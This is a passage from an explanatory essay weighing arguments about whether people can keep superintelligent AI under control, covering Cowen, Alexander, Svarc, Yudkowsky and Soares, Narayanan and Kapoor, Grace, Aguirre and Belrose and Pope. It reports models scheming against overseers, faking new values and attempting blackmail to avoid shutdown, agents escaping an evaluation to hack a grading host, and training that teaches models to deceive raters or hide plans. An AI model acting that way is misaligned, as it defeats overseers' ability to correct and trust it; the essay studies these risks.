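Cowen makes his own argument in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), an essay that first appeared on his blog Marginal Revolution in March of that year. He points out that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" about predictions of doom from AI, treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a working future, which makes people gloomier the longer they think about what might happen. He concludes that "we should take the plunge."

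Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. Alexander, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent, looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considered three possibilities.

Perhaps Cowen means that things which might kill everyone almost never do, and that only strong evidence should move us from that base rate. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No such ship has ever killed us, but that wouldn't reassure anybody. The base rate also depends on which comparison we pick. None of a hundred or so major inventions killed humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander can also count about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human or prehuman one and replaced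 it, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. That simplifies prehistory, since some of those species coexisted for a very long time, but Alexander only needs the comparison to show that choosing a base rate takes an argument, and Cowen hadn't given one.

Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one of many possible futures. The aliens, too, might be traders, missionaries, scientists or long dead, but thinking up more possibilities doesn't make them safer. Finally, Cowen might be assuming that an unproven danger is no danger. Alexander compares this to the early days of COVID, when, by his account, doctors took the lack of studies on human-to-human transmission as a reason to relax.

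Alexander is right that ignorance is no reason to feel reassured. If all specific futures are improbable, so are those in which things go well. And a broad outcome can be likely even if each way of reaching it is not. A restaurant may be unlikely to close because of any one problem, such as a fire, a lawsuit, a bad review or a rent increase, and still be likely to close.

His own rule for total uncertainty is less convincing. He says that if you are asked whether bloxors are greeblic, you should answer 50 percent. That works for a nonsense question with two possible answers, but for AI the probability depends on how many outcomes we list, as it did with the survival stories.

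Alexander also leaves out the strongest part of the essay, Cowen's argument about what to do. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about its landing. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, China may build the technology if America doesn't, and AI could help with other dangers. This argument avoids the safe uncertainty fallacy because it doesn't assume that AI will be fine. But it does assume that going ahead is better than the alternatives, which someone radically agnostic about all these futures couldn't know. Cowen isn't that agnostic, since he says he expects the good from radical technological change to outweigh the bad considerably. He can be asked to support that forecast.

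*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* tries to make the case for concern without an elaborate scenario. If the people building nuclear weapons said they weren't feeling great about their methods for targeting and controlling them, the public would have every right to be angry, and nobody would need a nine-part argument to see why. The comparison is a good reason to demand assurance from AI companies. But it gives no estimate of how likely a disaster is, and it would be just as strong if the builders' doubts later proved unfounded.

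### Svarc asks for a mechanism in return

Svarc's reply to the survival stories focuses on alignment. Svarc observes that nation-states already pursue long-term goals and favor some people over others, the traits from which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne inferred a serious conflict with AI. Some run sovereign wealth funds or maintain armies with no war in sight, and they don't work for the benefit of everyone regardless of nationality. We can expect conflict from them, but we wouldn't take that alone as a significant challenge to the view that they won't destroy humanity. We would ask for a "concrete mechanism" that leads from the conflict to the destruction, such as one involving nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people likely to be in charge of them.

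Svarc finds the same gap in the argument from power. Power helps with nearly any goal, so a capable AI will probably seek some. But a father needs some power to look after his children, and it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. The argument for catastrophe also needs the claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best plan is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. Svarc says Cappelen and his coauthors never defend this stronger claim.

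Svarc addresses the burden of proof most directly in a footnote. Cappelen and colleagues had complained that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer, didn't look like a way to prevent humanity's long-term destruction. Svarc replies that they seem to assume a "default path" to destruction, which the method then has to block. If there is no such path, a training method can have many faults without leading to humanity's destruction. Svarc also notes that negating each survival story would produce a list of "doom stories", which would need support like any other claims.

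This matters for the multiplication in the previous section, where alignment fails only if AI systems have aims that would lead them to destroy us. A system that misunderstands instructions, flatters users or competes with us for electricity is badly aligned in the everyday sense but may have no such aims. Anyone who cites ordinary misbehavior as evidence for a high chance of failure needs to explain how one leads to the other, which is what Svarc asked for.

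In their rejoinder, Cappelen and colleagues sympathize with the point about conflict but see two differences between AI systems and nation-states. First, states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power, and people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine. Second, Cappelen and colleagues are considering a long time frame, over which they don't think nation-states are safe either. They also say they meant only to give reasons for lowering the estimated chance that alignment succeeds, not to prove that it would fail.

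The point about deterrence weakens Svarc's analogy, but it removes an obstacle to destruction without supplying a motive for it. Fear of retaliation can't be the only thing that protects the weak. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and is still there. (It has allies, though, and people would have none against a superintelligence unless other AI systems took their side.)

Cappelen and colleagues come closer to giving a motive when they describe how people might treat AI systems. People may keep deleting them to make room for better ones, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals. An AI treated this way would have more reason to act against us than one we left alone. This gives three things to estimate: whether an AI will seek power and self-preservation, whether people will treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe will follow if both happen. Cappelen and colleagues cite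 tests in which models schemed against their overseers, pretended to have accepted new values, or tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. These results bear mostly on the first. The third, for which Svarc wanted the mechanism, gets the least support.

How complete an account risk proponents need depends on how much they claim. They want to show a significant chance of destruction, which requires only a plausible route, even if some of its steps are uncertain. Someone who says that destruction is nearly certain has to show that the routes to survival are closed. The same holds for optimists. Believing that we will probably survive requires only a decent reason or two, while claiming a 99.9 percent chance of survival requires an account with almost no gaps. Risk proponents have tried to fill in their side. For example, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch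 and Tsimerman, 2025) answers the question "But how?" with scenarios sorted by who, if anyone, intends the killing.

### Losing to a stronger player

Some risk proponents say they don't need to give the steps by which AI would lead to disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. Nobody playing against Stockfish 17, a leading chess program, can predict its moves, because that would take someone at least as good at chess, but it is easy to predict that it will win. Similarly, they say, the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goals.

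An optimist can argue that if Yudkowsky and Soares can predict a defeat without naming the moves, optimists should be allowed to predict a solution without naming the method. In 1910 nobody could have said how engineers would make air travel safe, but a person who bet on the engineers would have won. Both sides are offering a record in place of a mechanism, and the question is whether the records are good enough.

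The chess record is excellent evidence about chess. Programs and people have played under the same rules for decades, and ratings turn the results into odds. On the standard formula, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect about 0.3 percent of the points. But this applies only when both sides start with equal material. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates what should happen when one side starts with less. The program AlphaZero has a rating of about 3,500, and a strong grandmaster has about 2,500. If a pawn is worth 200 points, removing AlphaZero's queen should reduce its rating to about 1,500, and the grandmaster should then win easily. This result is calculated rather than observed, and a program that had practiced without its queen would probably do better. Still, it shows that a large enough material advantage can outweigh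 greater skill.

People would start with a large material advantage over any AI because they own the power stations, the armies and the data centers. They may lose that advantage, though, because companies and governments find it useful to give AI systems more to run every year.

The chess argument also assumes that the two sides have conflicting goals. We know this is true of Stockfish and its opponents because its programmers built it to win. A superintelligence would probably achieve its goals, but people would lose out only if those goals conflicted with what they need. An optimist who expects alignment to work can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about Stockfish.

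Air travel became safe largely because investigators found out why planes crashed. This shows that engineers often succeed in the end when a failure leaves people alive to learn from it. Koçak and colleagues identify the relevance of this record as one of the points on which Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagree. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. Yampolskiy answers that an existential risk allows no second chance. Neither disputes the history, but they disagree about whether it applies to a failure that nobody recovers from.

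For that case the optimist would need a record of engineers getting things right the first time. There are some examples. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, but earlier flights had rehearsed nearly every part of the trip, and the Moon didn't behave any differently because it was a rehearsal. *Wizards and prophets of AI* makes a similar point about adversaries. Past triumphs of technology were over indifferent nature, and a rogue AI would be able to model the world and carry out plans. Anyone with great faith in the human ability to overcome obstacles, it adds, should worry all the more about a nonhuman with the same ability. (People who protect banks and break codes do face intelligent adversaries, with mixed success, but those adversaries are other people.)

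An optimist can predict success without saying how it will happen only if failures with AI will stay small enough to learn from. LeCun thinks they will, because he expects AI to improve gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that no one gets a lasting advantage. He may be right, but that is already an explanation of why failures would stay small. Optimists need such an explanation to apply engineering's past record to AI, so they can't cite that record as a reason not to give one.

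### Eight purple whales

A reader who has heard many stories about how AI might go well, and many about how it might go badly, may settle on a medium-sized risk. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the same website. Suppose somebody predicts that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple. An imaginative person could fill a book with ways for this to happen, and somebody else could fill another with ways for it not to, but it would be silly to conclude that the chances are about even. The outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless the main forces shaping the world push toward it.

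They think a good outcome from superintelligence is a narrow target of this kind. They argue that researchers are trying to build AI systems far smarter than any human and will probably succeed, that current methods give people very little ability to choose what those systems steer toward, and that most of the directions the systems could take are bad. On this view, every hopeful story must get the same reply, that it picks out one narrow path and ignores all the others.

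Yudkowsky and Soares are right that counting stories is no way to estimate a probability. Thinking up friendly aliens, for example, doesn't make a starship safer. But we also learn little about whether good outcomes are a narrow target by counting the bad ones, unless we know what process selects among them. Hardly any random strings of letters form an English sentence, but nearly every line in a newspaper does because of how newspapers are written. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this when they say that the whales could turn purple if powerful forces were trying to bring it about. AI developers are trying to build systems that don't harm people. They may fail, but saying that they could succeed only by luck assumes that training gives them almost no influence over a system's aims. An optimist who denies that assumption has no reason to accept that the target is narrow.

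Koçak and colleagues find the same split among the podcast's guests and describe it as one between emergence and design. Pessimists tend to think an AI's aims emerge from training in ways its designers can't foresee. They most often argue that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Some optimists answer that AI is designed and didn't evolve, so it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous. Svarc is more cautious and makes no claim about what the aims will be, but thinks more capable systems might have more varied ones, including a wish to defer to people or to avoid violence. Svarc also expects very strong commercial pressure against building AI that wants to destroy humanity. However, that pressure depends on what customers and developers can see, so it wouldn't stop a system that was hiding its aims.

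The size of the target also depends on what counts as a good outcome. A future in which people flourish under a superintelligence that shares their values may be an absurdly specific target, like "exactly eight whales, all purple". One in which people merely survive looks more like "some whales", which is a much broader target. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that even survival is too much to expect, because humans aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem and the AI won't care about us even a little. But they would again be making a claim about the AI's aims.

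In a note on the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a person who can get no further than fifty-fifty already has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. That conclusion doesn't depend on how AI systems come by their aims, and much lower odds would support it too. But the person needs some basis for the odds, and someone who got to fifty-fifty by comparing happy stories with gloomy ones has used the method that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against.

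## Answers that deny that the smarter party ends up in control

Many optimists doubt that the smarter side wins in life as it does at chess, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume when they compare a superintelligence to Stockfish. These optimists think control depends more on law, money, access and numbers, and they can point out that the smartest people are seldom in charge.

### Boards, voters and clients

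At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He proposed that developers give AI systems something like a mother's concern for her child. The baby is a poor example of control, though. It can get its mother to feed it, but it can't restrict or replace her, and it can do nothing if she stops caring.

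Relationships between adults are better examples. Clients direct lawyers, boards direct chief executives, and voters direct officials, even though they often know much less than the people they direct.

A client who hires a tax lawyer usually can't check the advice, but other lawyers do much of the checking. One might give a second opinion, and another might represent the other side and profit from exposing a mistake. The client is also protected because the lawyer could lose a license and an income over bad advice. To get the same protection when using AI, people would need a second system about as able as the first and without the same flaws, which rules out another copy of the same model. Penalties would work only on a system that tried to avoid them.

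A company's board relies on pay, auditors and the power to dismiss to control its executives. Dismissal might work better on AI, since a model has no employment contract and a rival's product may be ready to replace it. But the board has to notice that something is wrong, and Enron's directors failed to stop a fraud by people who thought no faster than they did. Dismissal also assumes that the executive or AI will comply.

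Voters are also protected because an official who ignores an election result needs soldiers, clerks and tax collectors to go along, and they may refuse. AI systems would weaken this protection if they did those jobs, because the official could manage without the people who might have refused. If the systems themselves were disobeying, there might be nobody left in the chain of command to stop them.

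These examples all involve gaps between one human and another. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses a larger gap, restating the usual argument for catastrophe with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and do things far beyond any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe us out. If something about corporations makes them containable, she says, the argument about AI ought to include it.

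The most likely candidate, which she raises herself, is that corporations consist of humans, who can leak documents, testify or quit. So there are precedents for controlling a more capable party, but in most of them that party needs the cooperation of many people who can refuse. An optimist who cites these precedents has to explain why AI systems would keep needing that cooperation.

### AI as normal technology

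The most developed explanation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and they reject the view of it as a separate species.

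Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of losing control as having two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power lets them escape control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to ensure that powerful systems have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may rise indefinitely, but want to prevent the first step by limiting power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A program that reads X-rays better than any doctor has little power if it can only send a doctor a report.

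They also think the capability gap will be smaller than people fear, because AI should be compared with people who are using AI. Machines easily beat humans at chess partly because speed matters so much in the game. Running a nuclear reactor also requires some very fast responses, but engineers automate those parts narrowly and leave people in charge of the whole. At many other tasks, they argue, humans already perform close to the best that chance allows. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

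The second prediction matters a lot because they say that control will be far easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Grace gives a reason to doubt it in her list of tasks at which machines might far surpass us. In a competition, being better than your opponent helps no matter how good you both are. Persuasion is often a competition, and a person's AI adviser helps only if it is on that person's side.

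Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories around them. Mistakes slow adoption too. Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals that used it will be slower to trust the next program.

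During those decades, people would apply controls that engineers already use. Suppose a hospital has an AI agent pay its bills. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent can open invoices but not patient records. The bank holds each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. A circuit breaker stops all payments if the daily total passes a set amount, and auditors review the logs. None of these controls requires knowing the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor see such methods as a middle ground between relying on the model to behave well and having a person approve every action. They distrust both extremes, and say that in the second, either the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the firm loses to a less careful rival.

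They expect much of the pressure to keep AI under control to come from the market, with help from regulators. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media went differently, because it is hard to trace a social harm to one company's algorithm.

Few other optimists have supplied a path like this, with steps that people can check. One weak step is the idea that dangerous systems will fail early. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them, and whose owners shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. Early failures would expose a system that misunderstands what people want, but a system that understands and has other aims could behave well until it was given important work. They acknowledge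 this possibility and call it an engineering problem that AI and the ability to look inside a model will help solve. It may be one, but their plan then depends on solving it.

People might also give control away. The forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most or all big decisions. An executive who did so would keep full legal authority but might have no idea whether the decisions were good. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of handing over too much to discourage companies from doing it. Those risks will deter companies only if the first to hand over too much suffer for it before the rest have copied them.

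Their plan also leaves out military AI, which they say needs its own analysis, and they don't claim to know what comes after the world they describe.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the work of improving AI. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

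Kapoor and Narayanan made a larger revision in September, after hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known methods of control would have prevented this. But they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a system. The last admission matters most for their original argument, because slow adoption can protect a hospital from software it hasn't bought yet but not from an agent that escapes during a developer's test.

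They now say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. They want research into better methods, tools for applying existing ones, changes in how AI companies run themselves, and legal liability for what agents do. They remain "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up, but this forecast is more conditional than the one they made in 2025 because it depends on companies starting to do what they have so far neglected.

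Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents support their view that AI's dangers will appear gradually. The public learned of the agents' behavior while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, and it reacted fiercely. This is encouraging because it gives people small failures to learn from. It is weaker evidence that failures will always be discovered, since any agent that hid its actions well would be missing from the record.

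By November they were putting more weight on what happens after a failure. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organization called STABL and argued that resilience is the most neglected defense against AI risks and must become central. Resilience helps greatly with failures that society survives, but it can't replace control when a failure is too large to recover from.

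### Services instead of agents

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the benefits of superhuman AI could come from a collection of task-specific services. People usually imagine a superintelligence as one agent pursuing its own goals, but Drexler observed that customers mostly want particular tasks done, such as a translation or a circuit design. A system could do each of these better than any human, within fixed limits on time and computing power, and then stop. One service might propose designs for a bridge and another look for faults in them, and an engineer would choose a design. Even AI research could be done by such services, so AI could improve rapidly without any single system improving itself.

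In that world there would be plenty of superhuman ability but no smarter party to control. But somebody may still want an agent. Grace considers what advantages an agent might have over a person with equally good tools. An agent can keep the final goal in mind at every step, it doesn't have to keep stopping to pick up a tool, and some abilities may not be available as tools. She thinks stopping to pick up a tool matters mostly for small, quick tasks. Getting out a calculator is a nuisance at the grocery store but no trouble when you are buying a house, so the agent's advantage might be small for large decisions.

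In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had rapidly become much more useful and popular. This is consistent with Drexler's argument that nobody needs to build agents to get superhuman capabilities, since people may build them anyway. But the demand for agents means that bounded services will keep people in control only if something stops companies from joining them into agents. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to let AI do larger tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation".

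### How much power intelligence brings

Grace doubts that being cleverer than people would be enough for AI agents to take over. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and from the banks, laws and networks that let him use it. A machine somewhat smarter than a person would likewise depend on what society gave it. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived.

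She adds that intelligence seems to be a modest advantage even within one society. Someone with an IQ of 130 earns perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, and Mensa, the club for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. An AI system would also start with handicaps. It might have no property or vote, people might distrust it, and its owners would collect the money it earned.

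This is a good argument against expecting one slightly superhuman machine to seize power in a week. It is much weaker against many machines, because software can be copied, and a hundred thousand cooperating copies would be more like the Manhattan Project than like von Neumann. Grace says the outcome would depend on the total amount of machine thinking and how much of it goes toward gaining power. She guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks they might take power in the long run if nothing else changes, and she calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.

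People can also remove some of the handicaps. Since Grace wrote in August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, companies have given agents tools and computer access. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, doubts that isolation would be enough in any case. He argued in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

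### Speed and complexity

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that control must fail if the gap in ability between AI and people grows wide enough. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes superintelligent systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous amounts of data in mind and work together in larger groups than humans can. He concludes that people could not meaningfully control such a system because they could neither understand nor predict it, and that either they would hand it power or it would take power for itself.

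If an AI chief executive thought a hundred times faster than its board, and the board met every three months, each meeting would have to cover about 25 years' worth of work at human speed. The directors could read a summary, but they would have to trust whoever wrote it.

Unpredictability alone is less of an obstacle. Nobody can predict Stockfish's moves, but anyone can close the program, because it can affect nothing outside the game. Automatic limits can also cope with speed. High-speed trading programs seem to have played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators afterwards added circuit breakers that halt trading without waiting for a person to understand what is happening. These limits work when the designers know in advance what to measure. A price is easy to measure, but it is much harder to set a limit on a plan that nobody would recognize as dangerous.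 Aguirre's point about complexity is strongest for such plans, and controls like the hospital's would be least reliable against them.

Aguirre's remedy resembles Drexler's services. He wants people to build powerful tools and avoid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. But he doesn't trust the market to stop there, so he wants governments to cap the computing power developers can use. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI to a few trusted hands, because it concentrates power and makes society less resilient. If they are right about how capable AI will become, hard caps would do a lot of harm and protect people from very little. If Aguirre is right, ordinary safety engineering will work until systems outgrow it, and people may rely on it for too long because it worked early on.

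### The reply that superintelligence is far off

In 2023 an optimist could avoid most of the question of control by saying that superintelligence was decades away, and the 2022 poll of AI researchers gave some support to that reply. By March 2025, Aguirre wrote that the vast majority of experts no longer found "decades away" tenable.

The forecasts have since become much shorter, though not steadily. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75 percent. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that coding progress had been faster than they expected. Kokotajlo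 moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI coding.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AIs doing research than the best human team in the world with no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

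Their main reason was that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, which puts reality five months ahead of their original scenario. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

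On the same day, Kapoor and colleagues reported that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected papers by leading AI agents asked to do open-ended AI research. The agents did far better on tasks with an easily checked answer. Both findings can be true, because AI can greatly speed up a laboratory by writing code and running experiments while people still choose the questions. The rejections are a reason to doubt that full automation has arrived, but they don't show that it is decades away.

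Forecasters still disagree about the next few years. Christiano told Patel that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. In a debate Patel hosted later in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave people fourteen years to work out how to stay in control. He still agreed with Kokotajlo that people need a plan that makes sense whichever forecast is right.

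## Answers that rely on shaping and inspecting the system

Svarc doubted that imperfectly aligned systems would turn destructive. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope go further and expect alignment itself to be fairly easy. Their 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, "a tail risk worth considering". Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that Pope had already won a $50,000 prize that September for an essay disputing the idea that AI might suddenly become far more capable and abandon human values in the process.

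Belrose and Pope argue that developers can read and change every number inside a model, that training adjusts the whole model directly, that developers choose everything the model experiences, and that human values are simple enough for a model to learn early. They also have an unusual reply to Hinton's request for a precedent, which is that people already raise children and train pets with far weaker tools, so making a friendly AI should be easier.

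### What a training update does

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. To train it, developers give it an example and score its output. They then calculate, for every weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have improved the score. This calculation is called backpropagation. They move each weight a small step in the helpful direction and repeat the process with more examples, a procedure called gradient descent. In its simplest form, the rule for each weight is:

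new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as the weight increases. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, which is 3. For an input of 2, the right answer is 10, but the model gives 6, so its squared error is 16. The slope is −16, so a higher weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 3.16, the answer becomes 6.32, and the squared error falls to about 13.5. Developers adjust billions of weights at once in the same way.

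The update doesn't require the model's agreement, whereas parents can only set an example, reward and punish, and a child may do the opposite to rebel. Belrose made this comparison earlier in 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire* and pointed out that electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If we could observe and alter all of them, we could calculate the exact changes that would produce a desired behavior. Most people turn out reasonably pro-social even though their parents can't do this.

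Steven Byrnes thinks this gives parents too much credit. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he argues that children are born with drives that make them want to fit in and care about others. He thinks thanking parents for a child's kindness is almost as odd as thanking them for its four-chambered heart. Byrnes guesses that these drives could be written in a few hundred lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, parents' crude methods work on children who are already disposed to be kind, so we can learn little from parents' success about how those methods would work on a machine.

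Belrose also draws an analogy to the brain's reward system, which directly alters neural circuits and reliably gives people empathy, parental feeling and a desire for revenge. Developers would play that role for an AI. Sam Marks, an AI researcher who agreed with much of the essay, replied in a comment under Byrnes's post that people also become addicted to things, which looks like learning to pursue the reward itself. He added that humans may have come to value cooperation because they live among others of similar ability, so AI systems that deal mostly with each other might come to care about one another instead of humans.

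### Whether training would remove a hidden plan

Belrose says gradient descent is almost impossible to trick. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would make the plan less likely to survive, because training favors the simplest solution that scores well and the plan doesn't improve the score. In their joint essay, Belrose and Pope add that training would take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it for something helpful.

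*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a forum reply by a campaigner for a moratorium, calls this false. It argues that a system could want something unrelated to human welfare and score well because it understands that it must do so to get what it wants. Training would then make it better at scoring without changing its goal.

Training moves a weight only if moving it would have changed the score. If a plan stays dormant while the model behaves perfectly, the score creates no direct pressure to remove the plan. Any pressure has to come from the capacity the plan takes up, which could have been used to improve the model's answers. Belrose and Pope expect the plan to take up enough capacity to matter. Their critics expect it to take up very little, because a capable system needs the ability to plan anyway and can use it for almost any goal. Gradient descent's access to everything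 inside the model therefore doesn't settle whether it would change the model's goal.

Marks takes a position between them. He accepts that gradient descent makes it harder for a model to sustain thinking that doesn't help its score, and hidden goals aren't his main worry. But he doesn't think anyone understands training well enough to treat the argument as strong evidence. Byrnes notes that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. But he suspects this is because brains learn by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the example is weak evidence about systems trained like language models.

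### Good answers and answers that look good

Marks is more worried about a problem that can arise even if the model starts with no secret plan. Developers want a model to give good answers, but they can only reward answers that people rate highly. If a model writes a program with an error too subtle for the rater to notice, it scores as well as it would for a correct one. It may even score better by hiding a weakness than by admitting it. Training could therefore teach a model to deceive the people who check it, or to tamper with the sensors they rely on. Precise control over the weights doesn't help, because the better gradient descent is at raising the score, the more thoroughly it will exploit any difference between the score and what people wanted.

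Developers could stop training before the model learned to deceive them. If they did, Marks says he would want a stronger case that the model's good behavior was already robust enough to last.

Belrose and Pope argue that a society's values can't be very complex, because nearly everyone in it understands them and children learn them within a few years. They conclude that an AI should pick up these values early, and that one that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

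Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's coauthor, objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that this confuses knowing what people want, which everyone agrees a clever AI will do, with caring about it. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument he and Belrose made, which was that training can easily connect human values to a model's decisions, so developers get an aligned system before one capable of destroying civilization.

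That would answer Soares if true, but an example from Marks gives a reason for doubt. Suppose raters press a thumbs-up button whenever a model makes them happy. The goals "make people happy" and "get the button pressed" then fit every training example equally well, and both are simple ideas for a system that knows a lot about the world. A model can aim for the button only once it knows that the button exists, so the bad aim might appear suddenly in a larger model after smaller ones seemed fine. The *Quick thoughts* reply goes further and says that nothing in gradient descent favors keeping early values if a cleverer method scores just as well without them.

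### How far the argument reaches

Marks couldn't tell whether Belrose and Pope meant systems of roughly human ability or much smarter ones. He is very optimistic about the first kind. He worries about systems far smarter than anyone, which developers align in a laboratory and then release into a world where they interact with other AI systems in ways that are hard to monitor.

Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Byrnes's post, noted that the essay does address superhuman AI, with the claim that each generation of controllable systems can help control the next and that this could continue indefinitely. Greenblatt thinks this works if each generation can properly align its successor, but may not if people can only restrain the successor well enough to get useful work out of it. Both commenters thought a risk below 1 percent was too optimistic without an account of how this step would go.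 Greenblatt put the risk at around 15 percent even for systems with exactly human abilities, because companies would run enormous numbers of them at high speed.

The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. In the pause essay, Belrose wrote that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few systems suddenly become much more capable. People probably couldn't correct a misaligned system then, because it would be smarter than them and all their trusted AIs combined. Belrose expected gradual progress instead, partly because each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in computing power. Progress may still be gradual, but AI is now speeding up AI research, so developers would have less time to find and fix problems between generations. Repeating the 1 percent figure today therefore requires defending the forecast of gradual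 progress as well as the account of training.

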